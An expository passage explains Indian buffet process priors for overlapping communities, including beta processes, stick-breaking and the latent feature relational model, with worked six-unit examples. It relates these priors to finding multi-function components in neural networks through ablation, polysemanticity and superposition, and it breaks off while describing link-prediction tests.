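# Indian buffet process priors for overlapping communities, and whether they help find neural network components with several functions

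## Components, functions and three ways to record membership

The Indian buffet process (IBP) is a probability distribution over tables of zeros and ones. Each row stands for an object, each column stands for a group, and a one means that the object belongs to the group. An object may belong to several groups, and nobody has to fix the number of groups in advance. The name comes from a story about diners choosing dishes at an endless buffet. *The Indian Buffet Process* (Griffiths and Ghahramani, 2011) derives the distribution and reviews its uses in statistics and machine learning.

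Statisticians use the process to find overlapping communities in networks. A community is a group of objects that act or connect together, such as the members of a sports team within a friendship network. Neural networks raise a similar problem because their parts work in groups, and some parts appear to work in more than one. Switching off a part to suppress one behaviour may therefore damage another that relies on the same part.

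### Units and circuits

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks read from this list and add their results to it. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens it can draw on and adds a weighted mix of their information to that token's list. An MLP block works on each token separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. A neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of that calculation, and its activation is its value on a given input. Neurons, heads and MLP blocks are all *units*, or components, which are parts of the network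 that a researcher can switch off and study.

A *circuit* is a set of units and connections that together carry out a particular computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, distinguishes two ways to look for circuits. Some researchers define a behaviour by a collection of prompts, such as sentences in which the model must name the person who receives something, and look for a small set of units that recovers the model's performance on the whole collection. Others trace the computation behind a single prompt. A unit can matter on one prompt but hardly matter on average, so whether it belongs to a circuit depends partly on which prompts the researchers choose.

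*Ablation* tests a unit by experiment. The researcher runs the model on an input and records a score M, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Then comes a second run, in which the unit's activation gives way to zero, to its average value, or to its value on an altered input, while the rest of the computation proceeds normally. The effect of the unit is the difference:

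effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the unit's activation replaced)

If the score falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 3. Repeating this for every unit and every connection takes many runs, so researchers often use *attribution*, an estimate of how much a unit influenced a particular output. A common method multiplies the change in the unit's activation between two inputs by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to small changes in that activation. Two forward passes through the network and one backward pass give estimates for all connections at once. But the estimate treats the score as a linear function of the activation and can miss effects that arise only when units act in combination.

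Neither method gives a clear list of members. Networks often have redundant pathways, so the score may barely change when a unit that normally performs the function is silenced. Barez and colleagues also report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour. A zero in a membership table for a neural network therefore often means that no effect was found.

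### Why one unit may serve several functions

Early work on neural networks tried to give each neuron its own meaning, but this failed for many neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts results from Dreyer and colleagues, who examined a late layer of the image classifier ResNet50. They found one neuron that responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and another that fired for clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*. Under a stricter definition from Barez and colleagues, a polysemantic neuron must take large values for two distinct concepts, and interventions on those activations must change the model's behaviour in connection with both.

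The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a colour, that the network stores as a direction in its activations. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two neurons. Red is the pair of activations (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), three arrows at equal angles. The first neuron responds to all three colours and the second to two of them. To read a colour back, a decoder measures how far the activations point in that colour's direction. When only red is present, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a decoder that sets negative numbers to zero recovers red exactly. When all three colours are present in equal strength, the arrows cancel, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no colours.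 Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse the same arrangement in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The arrangement works well as long as features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together.

Small artificial networks learn codes of this kind, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) cites them as showing that superposition occurs in at least some situations. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored in two neurons, one feature each. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the two directions remain at right angles and no information is lost.

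The rotation increases the number of ones in a membership table with neurons as rows and features as columns from two to four, even though the network still stores the same information. Inside an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so neurons are a meaningful choice of rows. In the residual stream, no set of axes is special, so a table of its coordinates would be close to arbitrary.

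Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads, which are larger than neurons, are also polysemantic, and that some representations may spread over several heads or layers. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small additional networks that learn to reconstruct a model's activations, each from a few directions chosen from a very large set. Each learned direction is called an SAE feature, and researchers can study these features instead of neurons.

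Polysemanticity concerns what a unit responds to and affects, whereas a *multi-function component* takes part in two or more distinct computations. A head that copies a name from earlier in the text would not count just because the model uses it both to summarise and to translate, since it performs the same computation in both tasks.

### Partition, shares or full memberships

The simplest record of membership is a *partition*, which puts every object in exactly one group. The group names are arbitrary, so in the notation of Griffiths and Ghahramani, three objects with labels 1, 1, 2 form the same partition as three objects with labels 2, 2, 1. Disjoint groups of neurons, such as those researchers have found in the language model Llama, have this form.

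In *Nonparametric Latent Feature Models for Link Prediction*, Miller, Griffiths and Jordan use a high school example to show a problem with partitions. Some students are athletes and some are musicians, and each group has its own pattern of friendships. A student who is both fits neither class. The model could add a third class for athlete-musicians, but it would then have to learn about their friendships from scratch, even though it already has information about athletes and about musicians. Each new attribute can also double the number of classes, so ten yes-or-no attributes could require 1,024.

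A second remedy is *mixed membership*, in which each object has a share in each group and its shares add up to one. Airoldi, Blei and colleagues (2007) built a network model on this idea in *Mixed Membership Stochastic Blockmodels*. Each time two objects meet, each draws one group at random according to its shares, and the two groups drawn determine the probability of a link. They applied the model to 18 novices in a monastery and settled on three groups. Two of the novices, John Bosco and Gregory, showed relations in all three. The model suits a case such as a protein that performs one function with some partners and another function with others. But it gives an odd result for the student, as Miller and colleagues point out, because being more of an athlete makes the student less of a musician.

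*Multiple membership* drops the constraint and lets an object belong fully to any number of groups, including none. The membership table Z has a 1 in row i and column k if object i belongs to community k, and a 0 otherwise, so the student has a 1 in both the athlete and musician columns. Statisticians usually call a column of Z a latent feature, which is unrelated to SAE features. Z doesn't record how strongly an object belongs, so Griffiths and Ghahramani pair it with a second table of values that records strength separately.

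### Six units, two communities

A small example makes the differences concrete. A network has six units and two communities, A and B. Units 1 to 3 belong only to A, units 4 and 5 only to B, and unit 6 belongs to both. The table Z is:

| Unit | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

Six units make 15 pairs, and in 9 of them the two units share a community. No partition reproduces exactly those 9 pairs. If unit 6 is grouped with units 1 to 3, the partition keeps 7 of them and loses the ties between unit 6 and units 4 and 5. If unit 6 is grouped with units 4 and 5, the partition keeps 6. If unit 6 has its own group, the partition keeps only 4, and the one unit that connects the two communities appears to belong to neither. Putting all six units in a single group keeps all 9 pairs but adds 6 false ones.

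Mixed membership does better, since it can give unit 6 a share of one half in each community. But if two units link whenever they play the same role and never otherwise, as in the monastery analysis, units 1 and 2 always link, while units 1 and 6 link only half the time. With full memberships, unit 6 can be tied to unit 1 as strongly as unit 2 is. If unit 6 takes on a third function in a new community C, equal shares fall from a half to a third, as if its work in A and B had shrunk. In Z, the unit gains a one in a new column, and its entries for A and B don't change. Shares suit a unit whose functions compete for a limited capacity, while full memberships suit one that can perform each function without weakening the others.

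### Prior, likelihood and posterior

When a researcher has already named the behaviours of interest, they can use ablation to fill in a table like this directly, with one column for each behaviour. When the columns are unknown, they have to be inferred from the data along with the entries. Bayesian statistics does this with three quantities. The *prior* is the probability of each possible table before seeing the data. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data if a given table were the true one. The *posterior* is the probability of each table given the data, which by Bayes' theorem is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

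Suppose that the first five rows of Z are known and only the row for unit 6 is uncertain. In an experiment, ablating unit 6 damages the behaviours of both communities. The calculation below uses invented numbers.

| Unit 6 belongs to | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| B only | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| both | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

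The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.24. Here the data outweigh a prior that favoured a single membership. If a poorer experiment had given likelihoods of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, the posterior for "both" would be only 0.24, barely above its prior of 0.2. A prior has most influence when the evidence is weak. The IBP is a prior of this kind over tables with any number of columns.

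### Exchangeability and conditional independence

Two assumptions make such priors workable. The first is *exchangeability*, which means that the probability of a table or data set stays the same when its objects are reordered. Suppose a drawer holds three black socks and two white ones, and someone draws two without looking. The chance of black then white is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10, and the chance of white then black is 2/5 × 3/4 = 3/10. The draws are exchangeable but not independent, because drawing a black sock first makes a second black one less likely. Daily temperatures from January to July are not exchangeable, because shuffling the days would destroy the warming trend.

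For the six units, exchangeability means that Z has the same prior probability as the table in which units 1 and 6 swap rows. Under the prior, each unit is equally likely to be the shared one. Griffiths and Ghahramani consider this desirable when a modeller has no knowledge that would justify treating objects differently. With neural networks, a modeller usually has such knowledge, including each unit's layer and type.

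Two things are *conditionally independent* if, once we know some third thing, learning about one doesn't help us guess the other. For example, two neighbours who never speak tend to carry umbrellas on the same days. But if we already know it is raining, seeing one neighbour's umbrella doesn't help us guess whether the other is carrying one. The model of Miller and colleagues assumes that links are independent of each other given the table Z and a set of weights for how communities affect linking. All the dependence between links must therefore come from the memberships and the weights.

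The prior makes a similar assumption. In the finite model from which Griffiths and Ghahramani derive the IBP, each column has its own probability of membership, and every entry is drawn independently given those probabilities. If A includes a unit with probability 0.4 and B includes it with probability 0.3, the unit belongs to both with probability 0.12. Under this prior, overlap occurs at the rate expected by chance, so evidence of a stronger or weaker tendency to overlap has to come from the data.

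### Two questions

Z can record unit 6 correctly because its rows may hold more than one 1, which is true under any prior on such tables. Miller and colleagues say that a modeller who knows the number of columns could choose an ordinary prior. They use the IBP to infer the number of columns together with the entries. A good result from an IBP model might therefore be due more to multiple membership than to the IBP.

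The second question is whether the method identifies components with several functions. Suppose the posterior strongly favours two ones in the row for unit 6. The table would look the same whether the unit takes part in two distinct computations, performs a single computation that two groups of units both use, or responds to two concepts because of the axes along which someone chose to measure it.

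## How the Indian buffet process generates a membership table

Griffiths and Ghahramani derive the IBP by starting with an ordinary prior on a table with a fixed number of columns, K, and working out what happens to the probabilities as K grows without limit. This section starts with the finite version because the rules of the buffet follow from it.

### A table with K columns

Take N objects and K possible communities. Each community k has a probability π_k, the chance that any one object belongs to it. These probabilities come from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1:

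π_k ~ Beta(α/K, 1)

Each object then joins community k with probability π_k, independently of every other entry in the table. The modeller chooses the positive number α or infers it from the data.

The mean of Beta(α/K, 1) is α/(α + K). With α = 1, the average community includes a third of the objects if K is 2 and about one per cent of them if K is 100. Average community size falls almost in proportion as K grows, so the expected number of ones in the whole table, Nα/(1 + α/K), never exceeds Nα. For six units and α = 1, the expected number is 4 when K is 2, 5.9 when K is 100 and 6 in the limit. If the distribution of π_k did not change with K, the expected number of ones would grow in proportion to K, and an infinite table would give every object infinitely many memberships.

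Nobody observes π_k, so the next step is to average over its possible values, which statisticians call integrating it out. The entries in a column then stop being independent, because each membership is evidence that π_k is large. If m of the first i − 1 objects belong to a community, object i joins it with probability

(m + α/K) / (i + α/K)

Multiplying such terms down a column gives the probability that a particular set of m objects, and nobody else, belongs to the community:

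P(column) = (α/K) × Γ(m + α/K) × Γ(N − m + 1) / Γ(N + 1 + α/K)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole numbers. The columns are independent, so the probability of the table is the product of K such terms and depends only on how many members each community has.

### Letting K grow

Column labels complicate the limit. In a table with K columns, communities A and B of the six-unit example could occupy columns 1 and 2, columns 5 and 3, or any other of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs. As K grows, the probability that they occupy two given columns falls to zero, but the probability that they appear somewhere in the table does not, as these values for α = 1 show.

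| K | A and B in two given columns | A and B in any two columns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 in 100,000 | 6.6 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.035 in 100,000 | 3.2 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 0.00025 in 100,000 | 2.5 in 100,000 |
| limit | 0 | 2.4 in 100,000 |

Griffiths and Ghahramani therefore treat all tables that differ only in the order of their columns as one table and add up their probabilities. To choose which table represents the group, they read each column from top to bottom as a binary number and order the columns from largest to smallest, left to right. Community A reads 111001, which is 57, and B reads 000111, which is 7, so A comes first.

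Ignoring the order of the columns loses nothing when their labels carry no information, as in a model where swapping two columns leaves the probability of the data unchanged. The order matters if a researcher has reserved column 1 for one named behaviour and column 2 for another, because swapping them would change the table's meaning.

With the order out of the way, the limit exists:

P([Z]) = (α^K₊ / ∏ K_h!) × exp(−α H_N) × ∏ (N − m_k)! (m_k − 1)! / N!

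The square brackets mean that the column order of Z is ignored. K₊ is the number of communities with at least one member, and the last product has one factor for each of these communities. H_N is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

The factor α^K₊ contributes one α for each community, so a larger α favours tables with more communities. The exponential factor comes from the empty columns. Each column is empty with probability slightly below one, and the product of these probabilities tends to exp(−α H_N) as the number of columns grows. This limit is also the probability that the table has no communities, which is about 0.086 for six units and α = 1.

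The last product has one factor for each community, which depends on the community's size. With six objects, the factor is 1/6 for a particular community of one or six members, 1/30 for two or five, and 1/60 for three or four. The middle sizes have smaller factors because there are more possible communities of those sizes. The remaining factor, ∏ K_h!, accounts for duplicate communities, where K_h is the number of columns with a particular pattern of members. Two communities with identical members halve the probability because swapping them does not produce a new table.

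### The buffet

A simple way to draw a table from the same distribution is to fill it in one row at a time. The objects are customers who enter a restaurant in turn, and the communities are dishes on an endless buffet.

- The first customer takes a Poisson(α) number of dishes.
- Customer i takes each dish that earlier customers have tried with probability m/i, where m is the number who took it, and decides about each dish separately.
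- Customer i then takes a Poisson(α/i) number of new dishes.

A Poisson distribution describes counts of rare events. With mean λ, the probability of n events is λⁿe^(−λ)/n!. Both rules come from the finite model as K grows. The probability that customer i takes an existing dish, (m + α/K)/(i + α/K), tends to m/i. For a dish that nobody has tried, m is zero and the probability is close to α/(Ki). Almost K dishes are untried, so customer i takes α/i of them on average.

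The six-unit table arises from the buffet as follows when α = 1.

| Unit | Existing dishes | New dishes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | takes one, A | 0.368 |
| 2 | takes A (1/2) | none | 0.303 |
| 3 | takes A (2/3) | none | 0.478 |
| 4 | skips A (1/4) | takes one, B | 0.049 |
| 5 | skips A (2/5), takes B (1/5) | none | 0.065 |
| 6 | takes A (3/6), takes B (2/6) | none | 0.141 |

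The product of the last column is 2.4 in 100,000, which agrees with the formula: 1/60 for A, times 1/60 for B, times 0.086.

Customers arrive at the buffet in order, but the final distribution has to be exchangeable. Suppose there are only two units, with unit 1 in two communities and unit 2 in just one of them. The buffet can produce this in two ways, since unit 2 may take either the first or the second dish, and each way has probability α²e^(−1.5α)/8. If the units are swapped, so that unit 1 is in one community and unit 2 is in that one and another, the buffet can produce the result in only one way, with probability α²e^(−1.5α)/4. The probability of a single table with labelled columns depends on which unit came first, but the two totals are equal once column order is ignored.

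### The prior cost of a second membership

We can see how the prior treats overlap by comparing the possible rows for unit 6, keeping the other five rows fixed and adding no new communities.

| Unit 6 belongs to | Term for A | Term for B | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1/60 | 1/30 | 4.8 in 100,000 |
| B only | 1/60 | 1/60 | 2.4 in 100,000 |
| both | 1/60 | 1/60 | 2.4 in 100,000 |
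| neither | 1/60 | 1/30 | 4.8 in 100,000 |

If unit 6 already belongs to A, adding B halves the prior probability. Membership in both therefore has a higher posterior probability than membership in A alone only if it makes the data more than twice as probable.

However, the factor of two comes from how few other units belong to B, not from B being a second membership. If m of the other N − 1 objects belong to a community, the odds of joining it are m to N − m, regardless of how many memberships the object already has. These odds are 2 to 4 for B, so joining B would also halve the probability if unit 6 belonged to nothing else. They are 3 to 3 for A, so joining A leaves the probability unchanged whether or not unit 6 is in B.

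The IBP can now replace the invented prior in the earlier calculation for unit 6. Among the three options, it gives "A only" a probability of 0.5, and "B only" and "both" 0.25 each. With the same likelihoods of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the posterior probability of "both" is 0.73, compared with 0.67 before.

The table that gives unit 6 a third community of its own has probability 0.8 in 100,000, one third the probability of the table in which unit 6 belongs to both A and B. The prior thus mildly favours reusing existing communities over creating a new one for the unit that connects them.

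### The Chinese restaurant process

The IBP is related to the older Chinese restaurant process, which produces partitions. Each customer sits at one table, and everyone at the same table belongs to the same group. Customer i joins a table of m people with probability m/(i − 1 + α) and starts a new table with probability α/(i − 1 + α).

Suppose α = 1 and five customers have already arrived. In the Chinese restaurant process, if three of them sit at table A and two at table B, the sixth customer joins A with probability 3/6, B with probability 2/6 and a new table with probability 1/6. These probabilities add up to one because the customer must choose exactly one table. At the Indian buffet, if three of the five took dish A and two took dish B, the sixth customer takes A with probability 3/6 and, independently, B with probability 2/6. The customer therefore takes both dishes with probability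 3/6 × 2/6 = 1/6 and neither with probability 3/6 × 4/6 = 1/3.

Under the Chinese restaurant process, evidence that unit 6 belongs to B is automatically evidence that it doesn't belong to A. The Indian buffet process prior doesn't make the two memberships compete, but the data may. For instance, if A alone explains everything that unit 6 does, adding B does little to improve the likelihood.

### How many memberships and communities to expect

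The number of memberships each object has follows a Poisson(α) distribution. The process specifies this directly for the first customer, and it holds for every other object because the objects are exchangeable, so any of them could have come first. With α = 1, 37 per cent of objects have no memberships, 37 per cent have one and 26 per cent have two or more. The share with two or more drops to 0.5 per cent with α = 0.1 and rises to 80 per cent with α = 3. A modeller who fixes α therefore assumes, before seeing any data, how common multiple membership is.

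The total number of communities follows a Poisson distribution with mean α H_N. This is because customer i adds a Poisson(α/i) number of new dishes, and the sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, with their means added. With α = 1, the mean is 2.45 for six units and 5.2 for 100, and each further doubling of N adds only about 0.7. In one draw that Griffiths and Ghahramani show, with α = 10 and 20 customers, the first customer takes 17 dishes. The second takes 7 of those and 3 new ones, and the third takes 8 existing dishes and 2 new ones.

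The expected number of communities with exactly j members is α/j, for any j from 1 to N. There are N!/(j!(N − j)!) possible sets of j members, and by the limiting formula each set occurs as a community α(j − 1)!(N − j)!/N! times on average. Multiplying the two expressions gives α/j. With α = 1 and six units, the expected number is 1 for communities with a single member, 1/2 for those with two, and so on down to 1/6 for those that include all six units. These add up to 2.45, the expected total number of communities.

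The table contains Nα ones on average. The number of communities of each size is an independent Poisson count, and each community of size j contributes j ones, so the variance of the total is αN(N + 1)/2. For six units and α = 1, this variance is 21, while a Poisson count with the same mean would have a variance of 6, so the prior allows much denser and much emptier tables than the average suggests. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006), in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models*, state that the total follows a Poisson distribution, but that would require the rows to be independent, and units that share a popular community tend to gain memberships together.

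For a fixed α, the number of new communities depends only on how many objects have already arrived. Customer 50 takes 0.02α new dishes on average, whether the first 49 customers tried three dishes or thirty. *Extended feature allocation models* (2025) presents this as a limitation of a broad class of priors, citing a 2017 proof by James. It proposes models that also learn from relations among the communities.

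A modeller can also use a prior in which the number of possible communities is random but finite. *Bayesian analysis of product feature allocation models* (2024) studies such priors, which belong to a class whose probabilities are products over the columns. Every prior in that class is a mixture of IBPs or of finite models like the one at the start of this derivation.

### A second parameter for sharing

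In the one-parameter version, α controls both how many communities each object joins and how many there are in total. A modeller who wants many small communities can get them only by also raising the number of memberships per object. Ghahramani and colleagues separate the two with a second parameter, β. They replace Beta(α/K, 1) with Beta(αβ/K, β), and the rules of the buffet become:

- take an existing dish with probability m/(β + i − 1);
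- take a Poisson(αβ/(β + i − 1)) number of new dishes.

Setting β to 1 gives back the original process. For every β, the first customer still takes a Poisson(α) number of dishes, so every object still has α memberships on average. What changes is the expected number of communities, which is now

α × [1 + β/(β + 1) + β/(β + 2) + … + β/(β + N − 1)]

With 100 objects and α = 10, the table has about 1,000 ones whatever β is. They are spread across about 20 communities when β is 0.2, 52 when β is 1 and 157 when β is 5. As β approaches zero, all objects share the same few communities. As β grows without limit, objects stop sharing communities and the number of communities approaches Nα.

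Any two objects are expected to share α/(1 + β) communities, so Ghahramani and colleagues call β the repulsion between objects and 1/β the stickiness. In the six-unit example, the odds that unit 6 joins B become 2 to (3 + β). Adding this membership therefore divides the table's prior probability by 1.6 when β is 0.2 and by 4 when β is 5.

The second parameter, β, thus controls how many units a community contains, not how many communities a unit joins. Two tables can have the same share of units with several memberships even if their values of β differ greatly. In a study of multi-function components, α sets the expected share of such units, while β affects how readily the model adds a unit to an existing community.

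### An infinite collection of coins

The finite model gave each community a probability π_k, which does not appear in the buffet description. In *Hierarchical Beta Processes and the Indian Buffet Process*, Thibaux and Jordan (2007) showed that the beta process generates these probabilities when there are infinitely many communities. Statisticians had earlier used the beta process to study survival times.

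Broderick, Jordan and Pitman (2011), in *Beta processes, stick-breaking, and power laws*, describe a draw from the beta process as an infinite collection of coins with different chances of landing heads. Each coin represents a community and is tossed once for each object, which joins the community if the coin lands heads. In the one-parameter case, the expected number of coins with chances between x and y is α ln(y/x). With α = 1, there are on average 2.3 coins with chances between 0.1 and 1, and the same number between 0.01 and 0.1 and in each tenfold range below that. The chances of all the coins add up to α on average, so each object joins a finite number of communities even though there are infinitely many coins.

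The buffet is exchangeable because the objects' coin tosses are independent once the coins' chances are fixed, so the order of the objects does not matter. Customers' choices at the buffet depend on one another because the chances are unknown and each toss provides information about them. After six units, four of which belong to community A, the chance of joining A has a Beta(4, 3) distribution. Its mean, 4/7, is the probability that a seventh customer would take dish A.

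Working with the coins directly also makes the model easier to extend. Thibaux and Jordan arrange beta processes in a hierarchy so that several data sets can draw on related coins, and they use this to classify documents. Changing the supply of coins that rarely land heads gives another family of priors.

### Power laws

In the one- and two-parameter versions, the number of communities grows roughly as the logarithm of N once N is large. Many real collections grow faster. New words, for example, keep turning up as someone reads more documents, and most of them occur in only a few. Teh and Görür, in *Indian Buffet Processes with Power-law Behavior*, replace the beta process with what they call the stable-beta process, which has many more coins with very small chances. Its parameters are α, a concentration c, which plays the role of β, and an exponent σ between 0 and 1. After n customers, the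 next one

- takes an existing dish with probability (m − σ)/(n + c);
- takes a Poisson number of new dishes, whose mean is α multiplied by n fractions: (c + σ)/(c + 1), (c + σ + 1)/(c + 2) and so on up to (c + σ + n − 1)/(c + n).

Subtracting σ affects rare dishes most. With σ = 0.5, it halves the probability that the next customer takes a dish with one previous taker, but barely changes the probability for a dish with 100. Customers make up for this by trying more new dishes. The total number of communities grows in proportion to N^σ, and the fraction with m members falls roughly as m^(−1−σ). With α = 1, c = 1 and σ = 0.5, 100 objects produce about 21 communities and 10,000 objects produce about 224, compared with about 5 and 10 when σ = 0.

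Teh and Görür tested the model on documents from 20 internet newsgroups, with documents as objects and words as columns. The best-fitting σ averaged 0.47, and the model matched both vocabulary growth and the number of rare words much better than the version with σ = 0. It was barely better at sorting documents into newsgroups. When trained on 20 per cent of the documents, its first guess was right 79.9 per cent of the time, against 78.7 per cent for the version with σ = 0. When trained on 60 per cent, both scored 85.5 per cent.

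Even when community sizes follow a power law, the number of memberships per object still has a Poisson(α) distribution. Broderick and colleagues prove that memberships per object cannot follow a power law if the coins' chances have a finite sum, which holds for all the versions above. With α = 1, the prior probability that a unit has ten or more memberships is about one in nine million. If a neural network has a few hub units that take part in very many computations while most units take part in one or none, all of these priors describe it poorly, and the evidence for each hub has to outweigh the prior.

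### Breaking a stick

An infinite collection of coins does not fit into a computer, so algorithms need to find the coins that matter. Teh, Görür and Ghahramani, in *Stick-breaking Construction for the Indian Buffet Process*, provide a way to generate the one-parameter coins from the largest chance to the smallest. Start with a stick of length 1 and break it at a random point, keeping a fraction ν₁ with a Beta(α, 1) distribution. The length of the piece is the chance for the most popular community. Break that piece in the same way, keep a fraction ν₂ of it, and continue:

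μ₁ = ν₁, μ₂ = ν₁ν₂, μ₃ = ν₁ν₂ν₃, …

The first break follows from the finite model. Under Beta(α/K, 1), the probability that π_k is below x is x^(α/K), so the probability that all K of them are below x is x^α. This is the cumulative distribution function of Beta(α, 1), the distribution of ν₁. The same argument applied to the remaining columns gives the later breaks.

The lengths of the pieces that the IBP construction discards are the group probabilities in the Dirichlet process, the distribution that underlies the Chinese restaurant process. These lengths add up to the length of the original stick, as the probabilities of a partition must, but the lengths that remain after each break need not add up to one, since a unit may belong to several communities.

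On average, each piece is α/(1 + α) times as long as the one before. With α = 1, the expected lengths are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and an algorithm that stops after ten communities omits about 0.001 memberships per object. With α = 10, stopping after ten omits 3.9 of each object's 10 expected memberships, and reducing that to 0.001 takes about 97 communities.

A fixed cut-off is therefore safe only if the modeller has some idea of α. Teh and colleagues avoid a fixed cut-off with slice sampling, which draws a new random threshold at every step and considers only the communities whose sticks are longer than the threshold. This keeps each step finite without approximating the model. It also works with likelihoods for which Gibbs sampling, the usual alternative, requires difficult integrals. *Spatially Dependent Indian Buffet Processes* (2024) builds on the stick-breaking construction to define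 a version of the Indian buffet process for objects with known positions in space.

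## Network models built on overlapping memberships

The IBP is a prior over memberships only. To learn memberships from a network, a modeller also needs a rule that turns the memberships of two objects into the probability of a link between them. Statisticians have proposed several such rules, which differ most in how they treat pairs of objects that share more than one community.

### The latent feature relational model

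A table Y with a row and a column for every object can record a network. The entry y_ij is 1 if there is a link from object i to object j and 0 if not. Some entries are blank because nobody has observed the pair, and a common test of a network model is how well it predicts them.

The *latent feature relational model* (LFRM) of Miller and colleagues has three parts:

- a membership table Z with an IBP prior;
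- a table of weights W, with one weight w_kl for each pair of communities and a normal prior with mean zero on each weight;
- a link probability for each pair of objects, P(y_ij = 1) = σ(Z_i W Z_jᵀ).

Z_i is the row of Z for object i. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Multiplied out, the expression in brackets is

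Z_i W Z_jᵀ = Σ_k Σ_l z_ik z_jl w_kl

The model pairs each community of object i with each community of object j and adds up the weights for those pairs. A column without members adds nothing to the sum, so infinitely many empty columns leave the link probabilities unchanged. This is why the model can use a prior with an unlimited number of columns.

In this basic version, an object with no memberships has a sum of zero and links to everyone with probability one half. The full version adds a constant c, which is negative when links are rare. Suppose c is −3 in the six-unit example and the weights for A with A and B with B are both 4. The table gives the link probabilities for two values of the weight between A and B. The last row includes a hypothetical seventh unit that, like unit 6, belongs to both communities.

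| Pair | Communities | Weight between A and B is 0 | Weight between A and B is −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A; A | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 and 4 | A; B | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| 1 and 6 | A; A and B | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 6 and 7 | A and B; A and B | 0.99 | 0.73 |

With a weight of 0, unit 6 has the same ties to A as a unit that belongs only to A, while with a weight of −2, its membership in B weakens those ties. The LFRM can therefore represent functions that interfere with each other, but the same weight also governs links between units 1 and 4. If shared units don't follow the pattern suggested by links between pure members, the model needs another community to represent the difference.

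### Partitions as a special case

If every object belongs to exactly one community, the double sum has a single term and the link probability is σ(w_kl), where k and l are the communities of the two objects. The model is then a *stochastic blockmodel*, the standard network model for partitions. The LFRM can reproduce any blockmodel whose probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

A basic LFRM with K communities is also a blockmodel with up to 2^K groups, one for each combination of memberships, because objects with identical rows in Z have identical link probabilities. With ten communities, there can be more than a million ordered pairs of groups. The LFRM calculates all their link probabilities from 100 weights, whereas an ordinary blockmodel would have to learn each probability separately.

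*Learning systems of concepts with an infinite relational model* (Kemp, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2006) presents the infinite relational model (IRM), a blockmodel that infers the number of groups. The IRM puts a Chinese restaurant process prior on the partition and gives each pair of groups its own link probability. Comparing it with the latent feature relational model (LFRM) nearly isolates the effect of overlap, since both models infer the number of communities but only the LFRM lets them overlap.

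*Hierarchical Infinite Relational Model* (Saad and Mansinghka) extends the IRM to data with many kinds of relation. The model sorts the relations into clusters, then partitions the objects separately within each cluster. A country could therefore belong to one group for trade and another for diplomacy, but it belongs to only one group within each cluster of relations.

### Negative weights, covariates and several relations

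With negative weights, membership in one community can make a link less likely even when other memberships make it more likely. Miller and colleagues give the example of students in two distant places. If each place has its own community and the weight between the two is strongly negative, friendships between the places are rare, but the weights for athletes and musicians still apply in both. A blockmodel would need separate groups for the athletes in each place.

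The full LFRM also uses *covariates*, which are facts about the objects that the modeller already knows:

P(y_ij = 1) = σ(Z_i W Z_jᵀ + βᵀX_ij + (β_pᵀX_p,i + a_i) + (β_cᵀX_c,j + b_j) + c)

X_ij describes the pair, for example how close two countries are. X_p,i describes the object that sends the link, X_c,j describes the object that receives it, and the vectors β, β_p and β_c are learned weights. The numbers a_i and b_j let individual objects send or receive unusually many links. These terms can explain links that might otherwise look like evidence of membership. For example, a large a_i may be enough to explain a unit that links to almost everything, without giving that unit a one in every column.

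When a data set has several relations among the same objects, such as "likes" and "works with", the LFRM can use one membership table for all of them and a separate W for each. The monastery data show why it can help to keep relations apart. Sampson, the researcher who lived among the novices, had classed one of them, Amand, as a waverer. Airoldi and colleagues first analysed a network that combined the novices' answers to different questions, and missed Amand's divided loyalties. When they analysed six relations separately, Amand showed mixed membership in four.

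### How well the LFRM predicts links

Miller and colleagues tested the model on two data sets that Kemp and colleagues had used for the IRM. One records 54 relations among 14 countries, such as "exports to" and "protests", together with 90 known attributes of the countries. The other records 26 kinship relations among 104 Alyawarra people in Central Australia. Miller's team hid 20 per cent of the data, fitted each model to the rest and measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen hidden link above a randomly chosen hidden non-link. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

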